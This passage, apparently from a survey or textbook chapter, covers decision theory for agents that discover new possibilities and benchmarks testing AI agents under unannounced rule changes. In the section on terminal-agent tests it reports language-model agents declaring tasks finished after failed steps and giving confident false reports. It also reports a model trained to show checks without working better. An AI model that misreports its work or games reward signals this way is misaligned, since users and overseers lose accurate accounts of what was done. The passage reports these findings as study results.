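The safest source for D is a finite list of candidates. If a program tests 10,000 settings in random order without repeats, its chance of finding the one it needs is 1/10,000 on the first try, 1/9,999 on the second if the first fails, and 1 on the last if all the others fail. The designer can calculate D exactly because the list is known in advance. This works for a robot's joint positions or the buttons on a device, but not when the missing action is outside the list, as it would be if the walking robot's best way to cross the arena needed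 an arm movement that the search left out.

Estimating D(1, *t*) from a record of past searches seems more widely applicable, but the rate of early discoveries overstates the value. Suppose 500 of 10,000 settings are useful and the agent tests settings at random. At first it will succeed about once in 20 tries, which suggests a D of 0.05 and a quota of 88. When only one useful setting is left to find, the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the quota should be 43,821. A long run of failures is equally hard to interpret, because it may mean that nothing is left or that what is left is hard to find.

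Designers could also estimate D from a teacher's record by counting how often earlier learners discovered something useful after a hint. This gives an estimate of β for similar tasks and the same teacher. The estimate would be least reliable for tasks that are new to the teacher, where the agent is also most likely to be missing something.

A finite record of tries cannot show whether an agent's discovery probabilities have an infinite or a finite sum. Suppose one search has a discovery probability of 0.05 on every try, and another has 0.05 for the first thousand tries and 1/*t*² after that. The first sum is infinite and the second is finite, but data from the first thousand tries cannot distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter to an agent that can make only a thousand tries, since both searches would almost certainly have succeeded by then. In practice, the designer needs to estimate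 D over the number of tries the machine can make. If the estimate is too low, Halpern and colleagues recommend that engineers design the actions themselves instead of relying on automatic discovery.

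## Revising beliefs and values when a new possibility appears

The EMDP-GA algorithm gives a newly found state the average value of the known states. An agent that has just thought of a new possibility also needs to assign it a probability and decide which of its other probabilities to lower so that the total remains one.

Conditionalisation cannot supply these numbers. Suppose the flow reading on a pump has dropped, and a technician assumes that the cause is exactly one of a worn bearing (probability 1/2), a clogged filter (1/3) or a stuck valve (1/6). If she finds that the filter is clean, she rules it out and rescales the others to 3/4 for the bearing and 1/4 for the valve. Suppose instead that, before she has checked anything, a colleague asks whether the flow is normal and the meter is misreading it. She has no probability for this, so she has nothing to rescale. Treating the missing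 probability as zero would not help, because rescaling zero gives zero. She was also certain that one of her three causes was to blame, and conditionalising never lowers a probability of 1.

Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the present decision without further evidence or reflection. Even if the technician knows that meters fail, a momentary lapse therefore has the same effect as never having heard of the idea. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Expansion adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones, such as the faulty meter. Refinement divides the old possibilities by a feature the agent had not considered, such as which batch the filter came from.

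### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B exclude each other and both had a positive probability, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is the probability after it. Suppose the technician gives the faulty meter a probability of 0.10. The three old causes share the remaining 0.90 in their old proportions of 3 : 2 : 1, so the bearing gets 0.45, the filter 0.30 and the valve 0.15. The name comes from the fact that this undoes an ordinary Bayesian update. If she later ruled out the meter, conditionalisation would return her to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

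The restriction to possibilities that exclude each other is necessary. If the technician also thought it 50 per cent likely that the fault began on the night shift, she would have no reason to change that figure when the new possibility appeared. But the bearing's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45, so the ratio between the two probabilities has to change.

Karni and Vierø derived the rule from preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. They assumed that adding states does not change what the agent would prefer given that one of the old states holds, so earlier comparisons between acts remain useful. Suppose that replacing the bearing is worth 10 if the bearing is the cause and nothing otherwise, and that cleaning the filter is worth 10 if the filter is the cause. The expected utilities of these acts were 5.0 and 3.3 before the agent considered that the meter might be faulty, and are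 now 4.5 and 3.0. This order can reverse only because of what the acts would achieve if the meter is faulty. If cleaning the filter also involved restarting the meter, and this were worth 20 when the meter is faulty, the expected utility of cleaning would rise to 5.0, making it the better choice.

### When the discovery bears on the old comparison

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the old ratios often should change. When Einstein proposed special relativity, which nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of, physicists gained a reason to think that light has the same measured speed for every observer, rather than a speed that depends on the observer's motion. In another example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning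 his surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, although he has learned nothing new about what happened that evening.

Suppose the technician has given the bearing, filter and valve weights of 3, 2 and 1. It then similarly occurs to her that filters sometimes come in defective batches. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her filter came from one, in which case a clog is four times as likely as she had assumed. The filter's weight rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which gives probabilities of about 0.42 for the bearing, 0.44 for the filter and 0.14 for the valve. The filter is now the most likely cause, so she should check it first. Under reverse Bayesianism, the bearing would have remained more likely than the filter, by 3 to 2.

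Defenders of the rule could reply that she first thought of defective batches, which did not change the ratio, and then revised her odds as though she had received evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reject this account because nothing prompts the second step. Accepting it would also mean that the rule forbids little, since any revision could be described as a step that keeps the ratios followed by a step that changes them.

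A weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, keeps the old probabilities only on the supposition that the truth lies within the old possibilities. It can accommodate relativity, because physicists could keep their old odds about light on the supposition that Newton's theory is true. But the philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a counterexample. Someone about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed thinks that all such coins have a lion on the tails side, so she gives 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to a lion. She then realises that some of them show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 1/2, so if Stonehenge gets 0.1, the lion falls to 0.4. On the supposition that the coin shows either heads or a lion, the probability of a lion is now 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, but Awareness Rigidity requires 0.5. The example is a bigger problem for Reverse Bayesianism, which requires heads to remain as likely as tails and also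 as likely as a lion. Both can hold only if Stonehenge has a probability of zero.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule fixes how beliefs should change when awareness grows. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities stays the same when Awareness Rigidity holds for both and the discovery favours neither over the other, but they acknowledge that this follows from logic and is not a further norm. The technician still has to judge whether a discovery is relevant. Elmitt (2023) points out in *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*, a review of their book, that their case also rests on how they model possibilities. Each possibility is a record of which basic propositions are true, so adding one proposition alters every possibility on the list. This feature of the model supports their conclusion less strongly than the examples do, because another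 model might leave the old possibilities intact.

### A finer division of the same space

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesian theory can represent any discovery as a finer division of a space of possibilities that never changes. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book. She thinks it could be a novel, poems or something else. When she learns about short stories, she becomes able to tell "stories" apart from the rest of "something else", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were.

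"Something else" is a catch-all, a single event covering every cause not on the list. If the technician had included one, her probabilities might have been 0.45 for the bearing, 0.30 for the filter, 0.15 for the valve and 0.10 for another cause. After hearing the suggestion about the meter, she would then split the 0.10, perhaps into 0.06 for the meter and 0.04 for anything else, and leave the other three probabilities unchanged.

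Many philosophers have objected that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to an event whose content is unknown. De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without being able to list its contents. For example, someone whose friend loves experimental literature has reason to expect a book that is neither a novel nor a book of poems, and a physicist who knows how many successful theories later failed has reason to doubt the current ones. Named hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, for example when a non-physicist has heard of two rival theories and understands neither.

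The defence also relies on a rule of standard probability theory that anyone who gives a probability to a proposition must also give one to its negation. The technician can consider "it is the bearing, the filter or the valve", so she must have a probability for "it is none of these". According to de Canson, the catch-all is therefore already in the model, whether or not the agent ever makes a discovery. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can grasp all the other ways the world might be, and they point out that some people do not suspect that they have missed anything. A designer can avoid the second problem by including a catch-all in the model from the start, but that does not settle whether real people have one in mind.

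For repeated events, past experience can suggest the catch-all's probability. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses a family of rules for predicting that the next thing will be of a new kind, without saying what kind. After T observations,

P(new kind) = (α × *k* + θ) / (T + θ),

P(known kind *j*) = (*n_j* − α) / (T + θ),

where *k* is the number of kinds seen so far and *n_j* is the number of times that kind *j* has occurred. A higher θ means a stronger initial expectation of novelty, and a higher α means that past novelties do more to raise the expectation of further ones.

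Suppose the technician's records show 18 faults: 9 in bearings, 6 in filters and 3 in valves. With α = 0 and θ = 2, the next fault will be of a new kind with probability 2/20, or 0.10, and the three known kinds have probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. With α = 0.5, the probability of a new kind rises to 0.175. If the next fault is new, the counts for the old kinds do not change, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. Schipper shows that every rule in this family satisfies reverse Bayesianism.

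The formula assumes that the order of past faults doesn't matter, that the chance of a new kind of fault depends only on *k* and T, and that the chance of a known kind depends only on its own count and T. These assumptions suit a pump in stable conditions better than one that has just moved to a different factory, which is when the technician might most want to know the chance of a new kind of fault.

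On the refinement view, she can divide each cause according to whether the filter came from a defective batch, but this division does not determine whether the bearing should remain the most probable cause. De Canson separates the question of how to represent a discovery from that of how beliefs should change after it, and answers only the first.

### Beliefs held in reserve

Piermont (2021) generalised reverse Bayesianism. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) goes further by allowing an agent to abandon its old beliefs altogether. The agent has probabilities over causal models, which specify what affects what, and a reserve set of probabilities for each body of evidence that its current beliefs rule out. It conditionalises in the usual way until it observes such evidence, then switches to the corresponding reserve set. These reserve sets are the modeller's description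 of how the agent would react, not beliefs it consciously holds.

One example is a story about colonial India, in which a governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes and so reduce their number. Doing nothing has a utility of −2, and he expects −1 from the bounty. He has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the money. They do, some of the snakes escape, and the actual utility is −5. His causal model cannot explain the increase in snakes, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

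The governor finds his mistake because his choice produces evidence against it. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun will not rise otherwise. The sun rises as expected, and they never skip the ritual to see what would happen. Halpern and colleagues (2026) call this a steady state, in which the best act given the agent's beliefs produces nothing that would change those beliefs. They show that in a world without chance events, an agent always ends up in a steady state if the true causal model is among those it can fall back on, though its beliefs there may be false.

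When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one choice. Suppose it is sure that one of two levers pays off 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but does not know which is better. In fact, both pay off half the time. Whichever lever the agent uses will eventually look like the worse one, so it switches between them forever. It never turns to its reserve, because no single result is impossible under its beliefs.

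The technician's two discoveries show how the rules differ.

| Rule | She thinks of a faulty meter | She thinks of bad filter batches |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalisation on the old list | no answer | no answer |
| Reverse Bayesianism | bearing, filter and valve stay at 3 : 2 : 1 | they stay at 3 : 2 : 1 |
| Awareness Rigidity | they keep their old probabilities if the meter is sound | they keep their old probabilities |
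| Judging relevance case by case | 3 : 2 : 1, if the meter has no bearing on the rest | the filter can overtake the bearing |
| Refinement view | the meter's share comes out of the catch-all | each cause divides in two, and the ratios are left open |
| Reserve beliefs | no change until all three causes are ruled out | no change, since a clogged filter is already on the list |

Judging relevance gives the most sensible answers in both columns, but it is the hardest method to program because someone has to recognise that batches matter to filters and not to bearings. Reverse Bayesianism is a reasonable default for expansion when nothing connects the new possibility to the relative probabilities of the old ones.

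Whether people follow the rule is an empirical question. Schipper cites a 2022 laboratory study of reverse Bayesianism by Becker and colleagues, and has worked on his own experiments on how people predict novelty. Such experiments are hard to design because asking people how likely an overlooked possibility is makes them aware of it. Psychological research by Bramley and colleagues (2017), cited by Halpern and colleagues (2026), suggests that people learning about causes keep a single hypothesis and make small changes to it. People who reason this way have no probability ratios to preserve. Reverse Bayesianism would therefore predict their behaviour poorly, though it could still be correct as a norm.

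### Choosing before the discovery

Someone can suspect that she has overlooked something without knowing what it is. Economists and philosophers call this awareness of unawareness, and it can affect her choices before she discovers anything. Steele and Stefánsson represent it with a narrower catch-all than de Canson's. It covers only the things the agent thinks she may later be able to name, not every other way the world could be.

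They propose a principle called Awareness Reflection for such an agent. If she expects only to become more aware, her present probability for any event should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Suppose the technician gives "another cause" 0.10, and thinks that a manual she is about to read is equally likely to lower this to 0.02 or raise it. She should expect any rise to take it to 0.18. If she expected 0.30 instead, the average would be 0.16, and that should already be her probability.

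The formal argument for the principle is that anyone who breaks it can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose the technician thinks there is an even chance that her probability for some fault will become 0.3, but her current probability for the fault, given that this happens, is 0.5. A bookmaker sells her three bets at prices she considers fair, for 0.60 in total. The first pays 1 if the fault is present and her probability has become 0.3. The second pays 0.5 if her probability has not become 0.3, and the third pays 0.2 if it has. If her probability does not become 0.3, she collects 0.5 and loses 0.10 overall. If it does, she collects 0.2 and sells the first bet back to the bookmaker at her new price of 0.3, so she again loses 0.10.

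Awareness Reflection does not apply if the agent expects something, such as a drug, to distort her judgement, or if she cannot say what her later probabilities might be. It also allows her to violate reverse Bayesianism, because it restricts only the average change she expects, not the change a particular discovery brings. Steele and Stefánsson propose a corresponding principle for preferences, under which she should already prefer what she predicts she will prefer when she is more aware.

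Giving the catch-all a utility is harder than giving it a probability. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer the plan to doing nothing in every case she can describe, and still reject it because of the cases she cannot describe. Suppose the plan is better by 5 units of utility in each case she can describe, and these cases have a total probability of 0.9. If the catch-all has the remaining 0.1, she should reject the plan only if she expects it to be worse than doing nothing by more than 45 units when something unforeseen happens.

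An observer who knew her other utilities could infer from a refusal that she expects at least that much harm. But she cannot use that number to make her choice, because it is inferred from the choice itself. The inference also requires that she consider some cases fully described. If she suspects that every case on her list has a feature she has missed, there is nothing to compare the catch-all with.

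Karni and Vierø suggest that the catch-all's utility reflects how much the agent generally likes surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think experience can provide more than this. If the unforeseen effects of large new technologies have usually disrupted nature and society, the policy-maker has a reason to expect harm from this one. It is difficult to decide which past cases resemble it, since a policy-maker who looked only at new medicines might assign the catch-all a higher utility than one who looked at introduced species.

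### Mixing a guess with a forecast

Halpern and colleagues (2026) turn the guess about surprises into part of an act's value. In simplified form,

value of *a* = ξ(*a*) × *v** + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × F(*a*),

where ξ(*a*) is the probability that act *a* will produce something the agent cannot foresee, *v** is its guess at the value of such a surprise, and F(*a*) is the expected value of everything it can foresee, including later rewards. The agent updates ξ as it sees how often its acts surprise it.

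Suppose *v** is 0.5 and the technician can either run a new diagnostic routine or carry out a standard repair. The routine has a 0.4 chance of an unforeseen result and a foreseen value of 0.3. The repair has a 0.05 chance of an unforeseen result and a foreseen value of 0.35.

| | New routine | Standard repair |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38 | 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3575 |
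| Foreseen values higher by 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56 | 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.6425 |

The routine is better at first, although its foreseen value is lower, because a surprise is worth more than either act's foreseen results. When the foreseen values rise by 0.3, a surprise is worth less than the foreseen results, and the repair becomes the better act. An increase of about 0.064 would be enough to reverse the order. This is what Halpern and colleagues (2026) mean when they write that novelty appeals only when the known options are poor.

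The choice reversed because *v** stayed at 0.5 while the other values rose by 0.3. If *v** had also risen by 0.3, the routine would still have won, by 0.68 to 0.6575, since adding the same amount to every utility does not change a choice. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary here too, and the choice depends on how the guess compares with the forecasts.

That makes the model sensitive to a number the agent has little evidence about. With the original foreseen values, the routine ranks first only if *v** is above about 0.436. The model also uses the same *v** for every act, so surprises from running a diagnostic routine would count as just as good as surprises from disconnecting a safety valve. Whenever *v** was above the foreseen values, a higher chance of surprise would make disconnecting the valve more attractive. A designer could give each act its own *v**, but would then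 have to guess more numbers. In the policy-maker's case, the guess for spraying particles should presumably be well below the guess for doing nothing.

### Refining one's values

People can also be unsure what they want. Good's theorem shows that free information about the world never lowers expected utility, under conditions given earlier. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for what they call value refinement, in which an agent divides an act into more specific versions and works out how much it values each one.

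Suppose the technician values "repair the pump" at 6 and her best alternative at 5. She has not yet distinguished a quick repair from a thorough one. She thinks one version is worth 9 and the other 3, but she cannot say which, and if she acted without thinking she would be equally likely to carry out either. The average of the two matches her present valuation of 6. If she thinks it through first, she can choose the version worth 9, so she should expect to gain 3 over acting now.

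In general, let the two versions be worth *u*₁ and *u*₂, with a probability *q* that the unrefined act would have amounted to the first. The theorem requires that

U(act) = E[ *q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂ ],

meaning that the agent does not expect reflection to make the act look better or worse on average. The agent must also think it possible that the two versions differ in value, the act must be one of its current best, and reflection must be free. The expected value of the best option after refinement is then strictly higher than before, because the better of two unequal versions is always worth more than their average.

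Each condition excludes real cases. If the technician divided an act worth 2 into versions worth 3 and 1, she would gain nothing, since she already has an option worth 6. She must also be able to choose between the versions. Dividing "repair the pump" into "repair it successfully" and "fail to repair it" gives two outcomes of unequal value, but she cannot simply choose which one happens.

When reflection has a cost, London and Mohseni reach the same stopping rule as for deliberation, provided the gains from successive refinements shrink steadily towards zero. The technician would have to estimate these gains before knowing what distinctions she will find, which is difficult in the same way as guessing *v**.

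Refinement can sometimes remove a conflict between values without anyone having to weigh them against each other. Suppose a repair is better for safety and a delay is better for production. The technician may find a version of the repair, such as one during a scheduled break, that is safer than the delay and at least as good for production. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the agent's uncertainty leaves room for such a version, although the probability may be small.

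London and Mohseni extend the argument to games, where information can leave everyone worse off. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and any division seems to give one what the other loses. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything that matters to them. For two-player games of pure conflict with two options each, London and Mohseni prove that when one player refines an option by distinguishing versions of it, the players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium rises on average. The result requires the players to believe that the new versions might not be exactly as bad for one of them as they are good for the other. That belief is reasonable in a negotiation but false in chess, where the rules guarantee that one player's win is the other's loss.

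## Tests that change the rules in mid-task

The technician in the previous section thought of a faulty meter because a colleague mentioned it, but a machine working alone has to infer from its own failures that its model is missing something. To test this ability, researchers train an agent, change its environment without telling it, and measure whether it notices, how far its performance falls and how well it recovers. The US defence research agency DARPA made this design common through its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme, which it announced in February 2019 (DARPA, 2019) and has since completed.

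### What changes, and what the testers measure

SAIL-ON defined a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model, whether or not anyone had written the assumption down. Some teams built the tests and others built the agents, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023). A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. The Monopoly examples in the table are only illustrations.

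| Level | What is new | Example in Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | things without a will of their own | a third die |
| Agents | things with a will of their own | a moneylender who joins the game |
| Actions | what other agents can do | opponents can insure their houses |
| Relations | fixed relationships between things | properties change places on the board |
| Interactions | behaviour that affects several things | players who meet on a square swap cash |
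| Rules | constraints on everything | a limit on the cash anyone may hold |
| Goals | what other agents want | an opponent tries only to ruin one rival |
| Events | changes that no agent causes | a storm destroys houses |

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the test procedure in a grid world where an agent gathers materials to make a pogo stick. The agent trains until it succeeds every time. The testers then introduce the novelty, measure the immediate fall in the success rate, let the agent practise in the changed world and count the steps until its performance is stable again. Finally, they compare its success rate and speed with those before the change.

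The experiments compared a plain reinforcement learner with a hybrid agent that follows a plan and starts learning only when one of its actions fails. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

| Change | Fall, hybrid | Fall, learner | Steps to recover, hybrid | Steps to recover, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 0.69 | 1.00 | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Trader must be a square away | 0.50 | 0.94 | 96,480 | 350,880 |
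| Fences surround the trees | 0.41 | 1.00 | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| Crafting table is on fire | 1.00 | 1.00 | 252,000 | 127,200 |

Goel and colleagues write that the hybrid agents recovered faster than the plain learner from every change. After the fire, however, the plain learner needed only half as many steps as the hybrids. Even the quickest recovery took tens of thousands of steps, too many for most physical robots.

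The testers also made a fifth, helpful change by adding a chest that contained all the ingredients. The hybrid agent ignored it because none of its planned actions had failed. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, found the same weakness in some learners. When lava that had been deadly became safe to cross, some exploration methods discovered the shortcut and others never did. For the agents that missed these improvements, their usual behaviour still worked, so it produced no evidence that something better was available. A test that measures only the fall in performance would miss this weakness.

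Detection needs separate measures. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses the average delay between when a change is first observable and when the agent reports it, along with the rate of false alarms in an unchanged world. SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests combined the two by counting a trial as a success only if the agent reported the change and had raised no alarm before it. This standard is strict because small false alarm rates add up over many games. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each game would avoid one for 49 ordinary games only 61 per cent of the time (0.99^49), so if the change came in game 50, its detection score could not exceed 61 per cent.

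### The 2021 Monopoly agent

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent built for these tests. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents. The testers introduced one change during one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. They did not tell the agent's builders what the changes were.

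The agent did not plan far ahead, because dice, cards and opponents can ruin a long plan within one round. At each turn, it simulated every possible move one step forward and chose the one that led to the position with the highest value:

value = property owned + expected rent soon + expected rent later + prospects of a monopoly.

Rent here means rent received minus rent paid. The last term counts the potential rent from a colour set, halved for each property the agent still lacks. If the agent owns one property out of three, for example, the term counts a quarter of the potential rent.

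The formula took its rents, positions and dice probabilities from a list of expected values, which the agent kept checking. The agent could read some values directly from the state of the game but had to infer others from results, such as the price it received for selling a property. It updated the dice probabilities by combining past expectations with new rolls. If it started with the equivalent of 10 rolls of each face and then saw 30 sixes in 60 rolls, it would raise the probability of a six from 0.17 to 40/120, or 0.33. When an expected value changed, the agent used the new number in its next evaluation, so it replanned without any special procedure.

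Before comparing moves, the agent rejected any that left it with too little cash or unable to pay the highest rent it might face in the next round. In effect, this rule corrects the value formula, which counts money even though the aim is to win. If utility were the probability of winning, bankruptcy would already count as the worst outcome and the agent would need no extra rule. This is a better explanation than the one Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give, which is that the agent should accept a lower expected value in return for safety.

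The testers used three types of novelty: new classes of object or action, new attributes such as a different mortgage rate, and new representations such as a rearranged board. All figures are percentages, and each competitor column gives the best result among the other teams.

| Novelty | Detected | Detected, best competitor | Games won | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76 | 64 |
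| Class, easy | 40 | 20 | 71 | 58 |
| Class, medium | 47 | 20 | 65 | 62 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 24 | 29 | 43 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 90 | 94 | 69 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 20 | 62 | 46 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 3 | 75 | 58 |
| Representation, medium | 32 | 13 | 78 | 51 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 20 | 82 | 68 |

Under the hard representation changes, the agent detected the novelty in only 32 per cent of trials but won 82 per cent of its games, more than it won without novelty. Under the hard class changes, it detected the novelty more often but won only 29 per cent of its games, slightly above the 25 per cent expected for each of four equal players. Across the nine kinds of change, the correlation between its detection rate and its win rate was only about 0.17.

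The agent's design suggests why. A new position on the board changes a number already in its value formula, but the formula may have no term for a new class of property or action, so the agent can notice one without being able to value it. Strict scoring of detection may also have contributed, because an agent that raised a false alarm early in a trial would fail on detection even if it later adjusted correctly.

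The high win rate alone does not show good adaptation. The best competitor also won more often under the hard representation changes than without novelty (68 per cent compared with 64), so the new boards may have suited skilled players. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes measuring how much harder a change makes the task. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes a similar measure of how hard a change is to notice.

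### Terminal agents whose methods stop working

Language-model agents start with assumptions nobody programmed, such as that a standard command will do what it usually does. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work by typing commands at a computer terminal. The rules were changed before each task began, so the change interrupted a habit from training rather than a run in progress.

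The team used GPT-5.5 to solve ordinary tasks, list the assumptions behind its solutions and alter the computer so that one assumption was false. The goal and the grading script stayed the same. They kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the task at least once in eight attempts. This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. Seven models made five attempts at each task.

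Average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent in the first collection, from 63.6 to 37.6 in the second and from 56.2 to 39.8 in the third. The table gives percentages for the first collection. Its last two columns show how often agents repeated a failed method on a changed task and how often they declared the task finished straight after a failed or partial step.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Repeated a failed method | Finished too early |
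|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 17.4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 31 |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6, but its success rate on the changed tasks was 13 points lower.

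Individual runs failed in several ways. In one task, the usual command for starting a server in the background no longer worked. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log and started the server another way, but in another it kept issuing the blocked command. In a second task, the team had stored log files in a different text encoding, so searches for the word "ERROR" found nothing. GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious, but it repeated the search and then reported that the word never appeared. In a third task, GPT-5.5 built a login service and confirmed that the file existed, but it never started the service and so missed the setting that made the service crash.

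Good agents usually differed from bad ones in what they did after noticing that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the novelty in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of runs, respectively. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 per cent and found a method that worked in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. These labels call for some caution because a GPT-5.5 judge assigned them and GPT-5.5 is one of the models compared. The grading script, which involves no such judgement, shows a gap of 39 points between the two models on the changed tasks.

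When the instructions stated exactly what had changed, the models regained on average 71.7 per cent of the success they had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, and the rest from failing to work around a known obstacle.

### Strategies that cannot adapt

The opposite approach is to forbid adaptation and see which strategies still perform well. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested 30 fixed strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma this way under 20 changes to the payoffs, and 10 for poker under five changes to the rules. They measured the impact of a change as the average absolute difference it made to the strategies' scores against each other.

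In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose repeatedly whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing. The scores of players who always cooperated or always defected varied most across the changes, from about 0.35 to 0.65. The scores of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, varied very little.

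Much of this result follows from the scoring. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a zero-sum game, as Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge, so they made it resemble one by using the share of rounds each player wins. A round has a winner only when exactly one player defects. Against Tit for Tat, rounds in which only the opponent defects must alternate with rounds in which only Tit for Tat defects, so over 100 rounds their numbers differ by at most one. Tit for Tat therefore scores almost exactly one half, whatever the payoffs.

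By the same reasoning, the 20 changes fall into three cases: a lone defector still earns more than a lone cooperator, earns the same, or earns less. The seven changes reported to have high impact are exactly those in which the lone defector earns less.

The scoring also fails to reflect what a player would care about. After one rule change, players earn 20,000 each if they choose differently and 60 each if they choose alike. Every strategy scores 0.5, and Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy is irrelevant. But it matters a great deal to an agent that maximises expected utility, because each player earns 19,940 more when they choose differently.

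The poker results avoid this problem because in poker one player's gain is the other's loss. Swapping the players' hands before the showdown had the largest impact, about 0.09, followed by allowing only "all-in" or "fold" after the first shared cards, at about 0.07. The player that acted at random had the highest average robustness score. Its choices never depended on the value of a hand, so a new ranking of hands could not make them worse. A fixed strategy can therefore appear robust because it never used the information that the change made unreliable.

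### What a chosen surprise can show

In all these tests, the testers chose the changes. SAIL-ON hid its novelties from the agents and their builders, but its testers could include only novelties they had thought of and could program. The terminal tests are narrower still, because every changed task has a known solution. A score on such a suite is an average over the changes the testers listed, so it provides little evidence about how an agent would handle changes they did not think of.

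The scores also do not measure how often real changes make an agent fail. Singh and colleagues discarded changes that left the reference solution working, which made a fall in performance likely. A GPT-5.5 judge rated 72 per cent of the changes in the final sets as likely to occur in practice (4 or 5 on a five-point scale), but a plausible change may still be rare.

The tests are better suited to comparing agents on the same changes and finding where they fail. For example, stating the change in the instructions separates failures to diagnose the change from failures of skill, which would be hard to do from a record of accidents in the field.

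An agent can also score better on a suite after training on similar changes. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks and found that it solved 11.1 per cent of the changed tasks in the first collection. When they replaced half the training set with changed versions of the other half, it solved 29.5 per cent. In the second collection, which supplied no training tasks, success rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same procedure had generated the changes for training and testing. The gain is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to handle changes of this general kind, but weak evidence that it would cope with a kind the procedure never produces.

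Rewarding the visible signs of adaptation worked less well. In one experiment, the team gave the model extra reward for recovering from errors and checking the result. The share of runs with a final check rose from 49 to 87 per cent, but the success rate on changed tasks rose only from 37.9 to 38.0 per cent. The model formally declared a task finished in only 0.3 per cent of runs.

### After the alarm

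An agent that has detected a change but doesn't understand it can continue, explore or fall back on a safe action. To maximize expected utility, it should choose whichever option is best on average across the possible changes.

The agent first has to estimate whether anything has changed. Suppose a harmful change occurs in 1 per cent of work periods, and a detector catches half of these changes but raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of other periods. After an alarm, the probability of a harmful change is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0198), or about 0.20. Suppose also that continuing is worth 10 if no harmful change has occurred and −50 if one has, that stopping is worth 2 either way, and that a check reveals the truth but lowers the payoff by 1.

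| Choice | All is well (0.8) | Harmful change (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −50 | −2.0 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
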